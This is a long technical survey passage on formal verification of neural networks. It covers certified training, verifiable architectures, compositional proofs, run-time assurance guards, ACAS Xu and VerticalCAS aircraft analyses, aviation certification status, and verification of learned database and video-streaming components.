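### What to ask for before accepting a "verified" result

A reviewer should ask for:

- The exact network and property files, the verifier's version and its settings. If engineers quantised or converted the network after the proof, they need to verify it again.
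- A statement of which arithmetic the proof covers. "Floating-point sound" may refer only to the verifier's own rounding.
- The proven bound as well as the verdict. If a steering command must stay below 10 degrees, a bound of 9.2 leaves room for rounding errors, while 9.9999999 may not. The engineer should also supply a limit on those errors.
- The processor, libraries, compiler settings and number of inputs processed at once in the deployed system, and whether it always adds numbers in the same order.
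- A certificate, with a count of its holes and a separate check of any preprocessing. If the verifier can't produce one, a second verifier should confirm the result, and it shouldn't share a bound-computing library with the first.
- Test results on false properties for networks with the same types of layer, including any unusual settings.

If few enough input bits vary, testers can run every possible input on the deployed device. This avoids most of these questions, provided the device always gives the same output for the same input.

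## Making a setting easier to verify

When a verifier times out, a faster computer or more time often isn't enough, and the engineer has to change the problem. The engineer can retrain or redesign the network, prove a narrower claim, or leave the network unverified and prove that a simpler component will override it in time.

### Training with interval bounds

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds during training. These bounds usually come from interval bound propagation, the simple layer-by-layer method described earlier. The training program takes the lowest possible output score for the right class and the highest for each wrong class, then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores.

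Interval bounds are looser than CROWN's, yet training with them gives better results. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and so harder to optimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines interval bounds with adversarial training, which uses the most damaging images an attack can find. The method first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network of the same shape to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while the interval bounds keep the second network's ranges narrow.

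| Images and allowed change per pixel value | Accuracy of the teacher | Accuracy after certified training | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The adversarially trained teachers resist attacks well, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images tried on each, even with 1,000 seconds per image. Certified training makes such proofs possible but lowers accuracy relative to the teachers, by less than one percentage point for digits and about 20 points for the larger changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. The drop relative to an ordinary network is usually larger, because adversarial training also reduces accuracy.

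Better tuning recovers some of this loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for good settings for several existing methods. On Tiny ImageNet, one method reached 39.8% accuracy, with 30.7% of images proved robust. For the larger changes to CIFAR-10, however, they found little progress since interval training began. With proper tuning, the original method reached 35.4% of images proved robust, about as many as its successors. Published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. Results were worse when the settings were tuned on separate images.

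### A controller trained on sets

Set-based training uses zonotopes instead of intervals. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) encloses all outputs a set of inputs can produce and trains the network to make that enclosure smaller. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this method to controllers that learn by trial and error. In its experiments, controllers trained on attacks became more robust only against the attack used in training, while set-based training produced controllers that tools could verify for large disturbances.

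The ARCH-COMP 2026 navigation benchmark shows how much the training method can affect verification. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal area around (0, 0) after six seconds, or 30 control steps. Two controllers perform the task, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training.

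| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved, 412 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 135 s (640 pieces) | proved, 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved, 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | proved, 33 s (225 pieces) |

CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA could verify the standard controller only by splitting the problem repeatedly. The two networks are the same size, so the difference comes from their weights. This is only one pair of controllers, and the verification times don't show which robot drives better. A controller that reacts less sharply to small differences in position is easier to enclose, but it may be slower to correct a real error.

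The same idea works for certificates. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains and verifies a barrier function at the same time, instead of training it first and repairing it after each counterexample.

### Fewer unstable neurons and fewer weights

Training can also target unstable neurons directly. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty of −tanh(1 + lu) for each neuron, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on its weighted input. When a neuron is unstable, l is negative and u is positive, so lu is negative and the penalty is higher. Training therefore pushes both limits to the same side of zero. If the penalty is too strong, too few neurons switch for the network to represent complicated behaviour, because a neuron that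 never switches acts as a linear function.

Pruning removes weights that are close to zero, which can also make neurons stable. Suppose a neuron has 20 weights of size 0.1 and 80 of size 0.01, and each input can vary by 0.02 in either direction. Its weighted input can then vary by 0.02 × (20 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.01) = 0.056. If the central value is 0.05, the neuron is unstable. Without the 80 small weights, the variation is only 0.04, so if the central value stays the same, the neuron is always on.

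Xiao and colleagues found that fewer non-zero weights made some previously intractable problems solvable, and that the stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. But pruning changes the function the network computes, so the engineer has to retest its accuracy, and any earlier proof no longer applies.

### Designs with a simpler structure

Some architectures make certain properties easy to prove whatever weights training produces. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, raising any input never lowers the output, even if some biases are negative. The largest output over a box of inputs therefore occurs where every input is at its maximum, and evaluating the network once at that point proves an upper limit, even with a thousand inputs. This suits a braking controller whose force should rise with speed and with closeness to an obstacle, but not a controller that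 should respond most strongly in the middle of a range.

Input-convex networks make lower limits easy to prove (see the section on worst-case theory), but they can represent only bowl-shaped functions. This restricts controllers more than Lyapunov functions, which are often bowl-shaped anyway.

A two-level lattice network is more flexible. It divides a list of linear functions into groups, takes the smallest value in each group, and outputs the largest of these. The two-neuron network from the first section can be rewritten in this form, with one function in each group:

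y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁ − 1).

On the unit square, the largest values of these functions are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without considering any activation patterns. With larger groups, the output can exceed an upper limit c only if every function in some group exceeds c at the same point. One linear program per group can check this. Checking a lower limit takes more work, because the output falls below it only if every group has a function below it at the same point.

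This structure helps explain why lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters were easy to verify in VNN-COMP, though having only two inputs also helped. Any ReLU network can in principle be rewritten as a lattice, but the lattice could need an enormous number of linear functions. The engineer therefore has to choose this form before training and limit the number of functions, which also limits how closely the network can fit the data.

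Another design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz bound of 1, can be proved robust to input changes of up to 8/255 for 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images, more than any of the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compare. For changes of up to 2/255, the figure is 56.9%, compared with 65.1% for the best ReLU network.

### Proving a narrower claim

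If the network can't be changed, the engineer can narrow the operating range. In ARCH-COMP, smaller sets of starting states made some proofs possible for the quadrotor, the docking spacecraft and CartPole. A system verified this way needs a check that it starts within the smaller set, and a procedure for when it doesn't.

Reducing the number of inputs can save even more work. Designers can sometimes remove an input by training a separate network for each of its values. ACAS Xu does this for two inputs, so each network has five instead of seven. The drawbacks are that there are 45 networks to verify and that the system has to round the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to one of a few fixed values.

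A simplification can also remove the dangerous cases. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a system advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The pilot can respond with up to three different accelerations, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. To avoid checking every sequence, the tools used a fixed rule for choosing the acceleration. When the aircraft was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe if the pilot always chose the middle value, but both found a violation if the pilot always chose the value that brought it closer to the other aircraft.

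Shortening the horizon is the easiest change, but it is enough only if the task ends within the shorter horizon or a certificate covers what happens after it.

### Splitting a network into parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides one large proof into smaller ones. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the basic rule. If one component meets the requirement whenever an assumption A holds, and another component guarantees A, then the combined system meets the requirement.

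Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply this rule to successive parts of one network. Their tool, CoVeNN, has to find an assumption about the values passed between the parts. In their example, the first part passes two numbers to the second:

| Assumed ranges | Proved for the first part? | Enough for the second part? |
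|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 and −10 to 10 | yes | no |
| −3 to 3 and −5 to 5 | no | not yet checked |
| −4 to 4 and −7 to 7 | yes | yes |

The first row comes from ordinary bound propagation. CoVeNN then samples the first part's outputs to estimate the narrower ranges in the second row. The verifier can't prove these ranges, but the bounds it computes while trying are the third row, and they complete the proof.

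CoVeNN, which verifies a network in parts, proved 95 of 140 robustness properties on seven networks with up to 110 layers and a million neurons. The best verifier for undivided networks proved only 14, mostly because it ran out of memory on a 24 GB GPU. On the deepest network, Duong and colleagues needed only three parts to prove 13 of 20 properties, while the tools that didn't divide the network proved none.

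The method is incomplete and never returns a counterexample. Ranges also don't record how the values depend on each other. If CoVeNN cut the two-neuron network after its ReLUs, it could prove only the loose bound y ≤ 2, and no refinement could tighten it, because each ReLU's output does reach both 0 and 1.

The same rule can split verification between the controller and the physical system. For the cart on a track from −2 to 2, a proof about the physics shows that any command u that keeps x + u between −2 and 2 is safe. A neural network verifier then only has to prove that the controller gives such a command at every position on the track. Together, the two proofs cover any number of steps, as a certificate does. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach, using a logic for systems that combine software with continuous motion. *Compositional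 Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Zhou and Tripakis, also covers any number of steps, by finding a set of safe states that the system cannot leave once inside.

The physics proof takes expert work, and both proofs must use exactly the same assumption. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the second problem with Vehicle, a language that translates one specification into a training objective, queries for Marabou and code for a theorem prover.

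### Guarding an unverified network

A simple program could also check the condition on x + u while the cart is running, and substitute a safe command if the network's next one would break the condition. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The network itself needs no proof, so it can be any size.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch that chooses between them. The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

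Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v. The guard checks the situation every T seconds, the network can accelerate the car by at most a, and the fallback brakes at b. The network may stay in control until the next check only if

d > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

The first two terms are the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance after that. At 20 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds, a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared, the guard has to brake if the obstacle is within 42.8 metres.

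The safety proof has two parts. It must show that, from every state that passes the check, no command from the network can cause a collision before the next check, and that the fallback can still stop the car when the next check happens. If the first check passes, the car is safe for any length of time, because at each later check the guard either lets the network keep driving or brakes while there is still room. The engineer also has to show that the guard always finishes its calculation on time and that a fault in the network's software can't disable it.

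A cautious guard reduces performance because it will interrupt the network when there is no real danger. In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) reduced this loss for an inverted pendulum with a limited motor. An earlier method computed in advance where the unverified controller could safely operate. They added a reachability calculation that runs during operation, which made the usable region 227% larger.

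Shielding applies the same principle to systems with a finite set of actions. A program works out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks the others. For the lift described earlier, the shield can ignore the call buttons, because they don't affect whether moving is safe. This reduces the number of states from 126 million to 120. But a shield that only prevents the lift from moving with its door open doesn't guarantee that the lift ever reaches the passengers.

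All these schemes need a fallback that is known to work. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, a guard designed for 5 will switch to braking too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 18 metres per second. To allow for ice, the guard would have to brake 206 metres away. In other settings, stopping may be dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in flight. For general-purpose AI, discussed in a later section, it is often unclear what a safe fallback would be.

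The guard also needs sensors whose errors have a known limit, so that it can switch early enough to allow for them. If the distance reading may be up to 1 metre too high and the speed reading up to 0.5 metres per second too low, the switching distance at a measured 20 metres per second rises from 42.8 to 45.9 metres. If another neural network estimates the distance from camera images, it may miss the obstacle altogether, and the guard's proof depends on a network that may be harder to verify than the original controller.

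## Aircraft systems

Several of the field's standard test cases come from aviation. The best known is ACAS Xu. Researchers first analysed its networks one advisory at a time, and later in a loop with two moving aircraft.

### Why ACAS Xu's tables became networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advisories before any flight. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads to possible next states with given probabilities. They then used dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the encounter, to score every advisory in every state. The resulting table was too large for avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it in about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

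The networks use less memory than the table but add no new capability. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) groups ACAS Xu with other simple functions that have alternatives to machine learning. Engineers can therefore compare the network with the table it replaces. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that aircraft stay apart, because the designers optimised the table to make collisions rare, not impossible.

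### What the ten properties require

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks, in which the advice with the lowest score wins.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" |
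| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advice "weak right" | "Strong left" |
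| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different range of states | "Clear of conflict" |

Some of the ten ACAS Xu properties are false for some networks, so the 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition included 47 counterexamples. A network that satisfied all ten properties could still let aircraft collide.

Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are each flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more, which puts them less than a second from impact. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet, and a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally. Advice to turn is correct, but it can't prevent the near-collision unless the system also gave good advice much earlier. The properties also don't cover sequences of advice, so they would allow a left turn followed by a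 right turn that cancels it.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the complete system keeps aircraft apart. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, all of which favour the system. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, and it is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

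Bak and Tran added a step in front of the networks that rounds the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to a grid. As with the lift described earlier, the analysis then only has to run the networks on finitely many inputs, and doesn't have to examine their neurons.

The search goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small parts, according to position, heading, speeds, the last advisory and whether the vertical gap is closing.
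2. For each part, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. In this model, motion under a fixed command is linear, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only the states where they give the command that leads to the unsafe part.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, this part is unreachable. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

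Working backwards helps because the 500-foot circle has less than a ten-thousandth of the area of the system's operating range. A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 parts to check.

The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. The rounding might have caused these near-collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and exact inputs, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range of a slow aircraft, but this was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

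Such systems are often evaluated by comparing the number of near-collisions in simulation with and without the system. The second case shows that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some near-collisions that would not have happened without it.

A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right". At that moment the intruder's bearing changed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

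Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 near-collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical gap was closing, they found only one in about 21 million encounters. The intruder flew at at least 927 feet per second in every near-collision from the equal-altitude simulations, but the backward search found one in which the intruder flew at 390 feet per second.

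Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved checking 3.7 million parts, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found a near-collision when the aircraft used the original networks.

The near-collisions are stronger evidence than the proof because they show that the networks can fail even under ideal conditions. The proof holds only under those conditions, and only for aircraft whose software includes the rounding step. It also checks the distance only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

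These networks come from an early prototype, so the result is weak evidence about collision-avoidance systems in service. But it shows that closed-loop analysis of the full operating range is feasible when the state has few dimensions.

Earlier closed-loop studies covered less. One proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system related to ACAS Xu with smaller networks, at a single speed for each aircraft. According to Bak and Tran, the proof took 227 processor-hours and divided the states into 74 million parts. At the same two speeds, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 61 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours. However, the HorizontalCAS method can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's method assumes are absent. Other researchers analysed the ACAS Xu networks forwards in time, but only for specific encounters with small sets of starting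 states.

### VerticalCAS in ARCH-COMP 2026

VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend instead of turning. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and takes three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

In the benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. For the two fixed rules that replace the pilot's free choice of acceleration, Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

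| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same results in all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which tested only the middle rule, matched them in its four. Each case took less than half a second, so computing time isn't the obstacle here.

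The proofs don't cover a pilot who mixes accelerations. Even always moving towards the intruder may not be the worst case, because a different early choice could change the later advice.

A violation in this benchmark means that the vertical gap became too small, not that the aircraft nearly collided. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the benchmark covers only the first ten seconds.

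No network could have passed at the two steeper descents. The benchmark limits upward acceleration to a third of that due to gravity. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descends at 25.5 feet per second and immediately accelerates upward at this limit, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder two seconds later. These violations occur because the starting set is too demanding, not because the networks are at fault. At 22.5 feet per second, the same acceleration would keep the aircraft more than 105 feet above the intruder, so the outcome depends on the advice and the pilot's response.

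### Estimating wear and replacing slow calculations

Some aviation networks only estimate a quantity, so their properties don't involve a control loop. Collins Aerospace's remaining-life networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but at most 16 of them vary in the robustness properties. The monotonicity properties express engineering knowledge, for example, that signs of increasing wear should not raise the estimate.

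These networks were the test case in Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), a joint project between Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the networks estimate the life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. A wrong estimate could delay a repair, but the networks don't directly control an aircraft in flight.

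A surrogate model is a network that imitates a calculation too slow or too large for an aircraft's computer. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes a stability property for such networks. For a chosen input X, let every input vary by up to 5% and give each output fᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. For a changed input Z, define

g(Z) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(Z)).

The function g(Z) is the largest amount by which any output exceeds its limits. If the maximum of g over all allowed Z is zero or less, every output stays within its limits. A verifier therefore has to bound only one number, however many outputs the network has.

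Ducoffe also lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a requirement for surrogates. Monotonicity can make a whole-domain proof much easier. Suppose a network f replaces a calculation d of an aircraft's braking distance, and it must never underestimate. Both should increase with speed. For any speed between a and b, it is then enough to check that

f(a) ≥ d(b),

because the network's estimate is at least f(a) throughout the interval and the true distance is at most d(b). With steady braking at 3 metres per second squared, the true distance is 600 metres from 60 metres per second and 620 metres from 61. The network must therefore return at least 620 metres at 60 metres per second, a margin of 20 metres. If the intervals are a tenth as wide, the margin falls to 2 metres. With three such inputs, each divided into 100 parts, a million comparisons cover the whole domain. The engineer still has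 to prove that the network is monotonic, for example by training it without negative weights, and to know that the true distance is too.

Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, also seeks guarantees that cover the whole input domain. He repeatedly divides the input space and uses formal verification to bound a network's error on inputs outside its training data. The method is for functions with few inputs, each with known limits.

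### Which inputs an aircraft can encounter

All these proofs depend on the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers often take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination. But aircraft sensor readings depend on one another. If altitudes run from sea level to 40,000 feet and temperatures from −60 to 40 degrees Celsius, the domain includes 40 degrees at 40,000 feet, which does not occur in flight. A counterexample there would not matter for certification.

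Cong Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, proposes using the convex hull of the data instead. This is the set of all weighted averages of the recorded points:

x = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, with every λ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

Leading verifiers can use this description directly because its constraints are linear. The hull excludes many impossible combinations, but also any real condition more extreme than those in the data. An aircraft that relied on such a proof would need to detect when it left the hull.

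Images are harder to describe in this way. The taxiing proofs described earlier cover only the pictures that an image generator can produce, and the controller is a research benchmark. Cofer ranks visual landing among the hardest applications to assure, because vision networks are very large and it is hard to write complete requirements for what they should recognise.

Boeing's collision-avoidance planner was closer to practical use. Cofer reports that Collins used Marabou to prove that the planner's network always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The analysis also showed that the network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance considered, which was unintended.

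In a separate demonstration, Collins added a run-time assurance system that predicted the aircraft's path under the network's plan and could switch to a backup planner. The tests included a deliberately defective network.

### What regulators accept

Developers of conventional aviation software have to trace each part of the code to a requirement and write tests that exercise the program's whole structure. Cofer explains that this doesn't work for neural networks because a few tests can easily exercise every line of a network's code, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Regulators therefore need other evidence that training hasn't introduced unintended behaviour.

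ForMuLA's report, published in April 2023, concluded that formal methods can help meet several of EASA's certification objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. But the tools need further development to handle larger networks and more inputs, the report found. An EASA research project on approving machine learning, launched in May 2022, drew on these results and used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases.

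For the most safety-critical functions, Cofer suggests starting with networks that have a few sensor inputs with known ranges, and explicitly excludes images. He lists formal methods, mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing as ways to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, he suggests testing the network as a black box, supported by information about its data and operating conditions.

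EASA's guidance distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that works with them (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). Its latest concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA also proposed its first AI rules for aviation in November 2025, setting general standards for Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation. By September 2026, EASA had closed the comment period but not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

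The industry standard isn't final either. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on it since 2019, under the designations ED-324 (EUROCAE) and ARP6983 (SAE). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but as of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A supporting document on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

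*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on US research from 2021 to 2024, also notes that it remains unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

Companies can seek approval before the standard is finished. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* reports that certification projects already apply its guidance through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product when the general rules don't fit. The roadmap does not show that any of these products relies on exhaustive verification of a neural network, and nothing EASA, EUROCAE or Collins has published on the projects establishes that a certified airborne product does. Functions such as fuel measurement, which Cofer places among the simple applications, are the most likely first candidates because engineers can state the full range of inputs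 and compare the network with an existing calculation.

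## Vehicles, medical devices, power grids, computer systems and other uses

Outside aviation, researchers have run verifiers on networks that look up database records, set the output of power plants, follow the car in front and classify malware. The table lists the main cases, with figures from Ladner and colleagues; Sasaki and colleagues; Lin, He and colleagues (*NN4SysBench*, 2024); and Yang, Saxena and colleagues (*C3*, 2024).

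| Use | Inputs that vary | Network size | Horizon | Property, and what the proof covers | Best result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 33,000–66,000 parameters | one pass | Predicted position within an error limit; whole key range | all competition problems proved | benchmark |
| Database row estimates | up to 154, or 308 for pairs of queries | 103,000–25 million parameters | one pass | Estimate close to the true count, and never lower for a wider query; sampled queries | all competition problems proved | benchmark |
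| Video bitrate | up to 48, or 96 for pairs | 103,000–527,000 parameters | one pass | No worst choice in good conditions, no best choice in bad ones; extreme conditions | all competition problems proved | benchmark |
| Congestion control | recent queueing delays | 2 layers of 256 neurons | one decision | No faster sending when delays are long, no slower sending when they are short; recorded conditions | 54–75% of pieces proved | prototype |
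| AC power flow | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 parameters | one pass | Grid limits broken by no more than a tolerance; near known load patterns | 62 proofs, 6 counterexamples, 1 undecided | benchmark |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 steps | Safe gap; one braking scenario | proved | benchmark |
| Navigating robot | 2 | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 30 steps | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal; one small starting area | proved | benchmark |
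| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 steps | Speed limit; one large starting area | undecided | benchmark |
| Control tasks with safety certificates | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 parameters | unlimited | The system never leaves a safe region; whole state space | 6 proofs, 6 counterexamples | benchmark |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million parameters | one pass | Not yet described; probably near sample files | 121 proofs, 29 counterexamples | benchmark |

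None of these rows is evidence of an exhaustively verified network in everyday use. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neural networks were not widely deployed in computer systems, largely because developers can't tell what the networks have learned. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) attributes slow adoption in power grids to the lack of worst-case guarantees.

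### Database components

A database index links each key, such as a customer number, to the position of its record. A learned index replaces the usual search tree with a neural network that predicts the position from the key. The database then searches a small window around the prediction, so it will find the record if the network's error never exceeds the reach of that window.

An engineer can check the keys already in the database by running the network once on each. Missing keys are harder to check. Lin and colleagues note that a learned index may return a faraway position for a missing key, and a request for all customers between two numbers may well start from a number that no customer has.

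When only one input varies, a proof over the whole key range is realistic. A network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLUs has about 33,000 parameters, and the bound from the section on worst-case theory is 128³, or about 2.1 million regions. A program could list that many regions and compare the network's output in each with the true positions. The specification is bulkier than the network. Lin and colleagues need 150,000 entries to cover the key space, each pairing a range of keys with a range of positions. A verifier checking the entries one at a time, at one second each, would need about 42 hours.

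The proof also goes out of date quickly. Inserting one record shifts the position of every record after it, so a database that changes all day would need constant re-verification. Many databases could do without the proof, because they can widen the search whenever the key isn't in the predicted window. A bad prediction then slows the lookup but doesn't return the wrong record.

In the original design, one network picks which of several others should handle the key. Verifiers had trouble with this selection step, so the benchmark's developers trained a single larger network for the competition instead. A proof about the larger network does not necessarily hold for the original design.

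Cardinality estimation predicts how many rows a query will return, so that the database can choose an efficient way to run it. The network takes up to 154 inputs describing the query. Lin and colleagues want the estimate to be close to the true count and never to fall when the query covers a wider range. The second requirement compares two queries, which doubles the inputs to up to 308. They generate their specifications by filling in templates at random, so the proofs cover a sample of queries. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems in the group that includes index, cardinality and bitrate networks. These problems are not easy, since PyRAT proved 163, NeuralSAT 121, and bound propagation without splitting only 26.

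A learned job scheduler in the same collection shows how misleading parameter counts can be. It has only 3,000 parameters, but it has 4,300 inputs and the longest path through its calculation has 217 operations. One requirement is that it never start a job before the jobs it depends on have finished. Ordinary code can enforce this by removing jobs that aren't ready from the list of choices, whatever the size of the network.

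The other component is a learned Bloom filter, which predicts whether an item belongs to a stored set. It has one input and 133,000 parameters, so size isn't a problem. But the requirement is a limit on how often false alarms occur, which most verifiers can't express. Because the filter has only one input, a program could still list the ranges in which it outputs "yes" and add up their lengths. This gives the exact false-alarm rate if all keys are equally likely.

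### Video and network traffic

A video player chooses a bitrate for each chunk of video. Higher bitrates look better but may make playback stall. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* that it is hard to define a wrong choice. People can label a photograph, but even an expert may not know which bitrates are mistakes when the buffer is half full and the connection fluctuates. Existing specifications therefore concentrate on extremes, such as requiring the player not to choose the worst resolution when downloads are fast.

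Such rules can miss real faults. Chaudhary and colleagues recount that Pensieve, a well-known network for choosing bitrates, systematically avoided two of them, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. A rule about extremes would not have caught this fault, because neither bitrate is the lowest or highest choice.

Their tool, SpecTRA, derives specifications from the older algorithms that the network is meant to replace. It collects recorded decisions from several of these algorithms and looks for situations in which none of them used certain available choices. It then groups similar situations into boxes. For example, if the older algorithms always chose one of the two lowest bitrates when the buffer was nearly empty and downloads were slow, the specification for that box forbids all other bitrates.

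SpecTRA tries to make the total volume of the boxes as small as possible under three conditions:

- the boxes together contain at least a set share of the informative recorded situations;
- each box on its own contains at least a smaller set share;
- each box permits no more than a set number of choices.

Small boxes matter because a box also covers situations that nobody recorded, where the older algorithms might have acted differently. A more basic difficulty is that developers want the network to beat the older algorithms, which it can only do by sometimes disagreeing with them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the specifications as guidance, not strict requirements. They also used them to find previously unknown weaknesses, which is probably the better use, because an engineer can learn from a counterexample even when the rule is debatable, while a proof that the network follows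 such a rule is much less useful.

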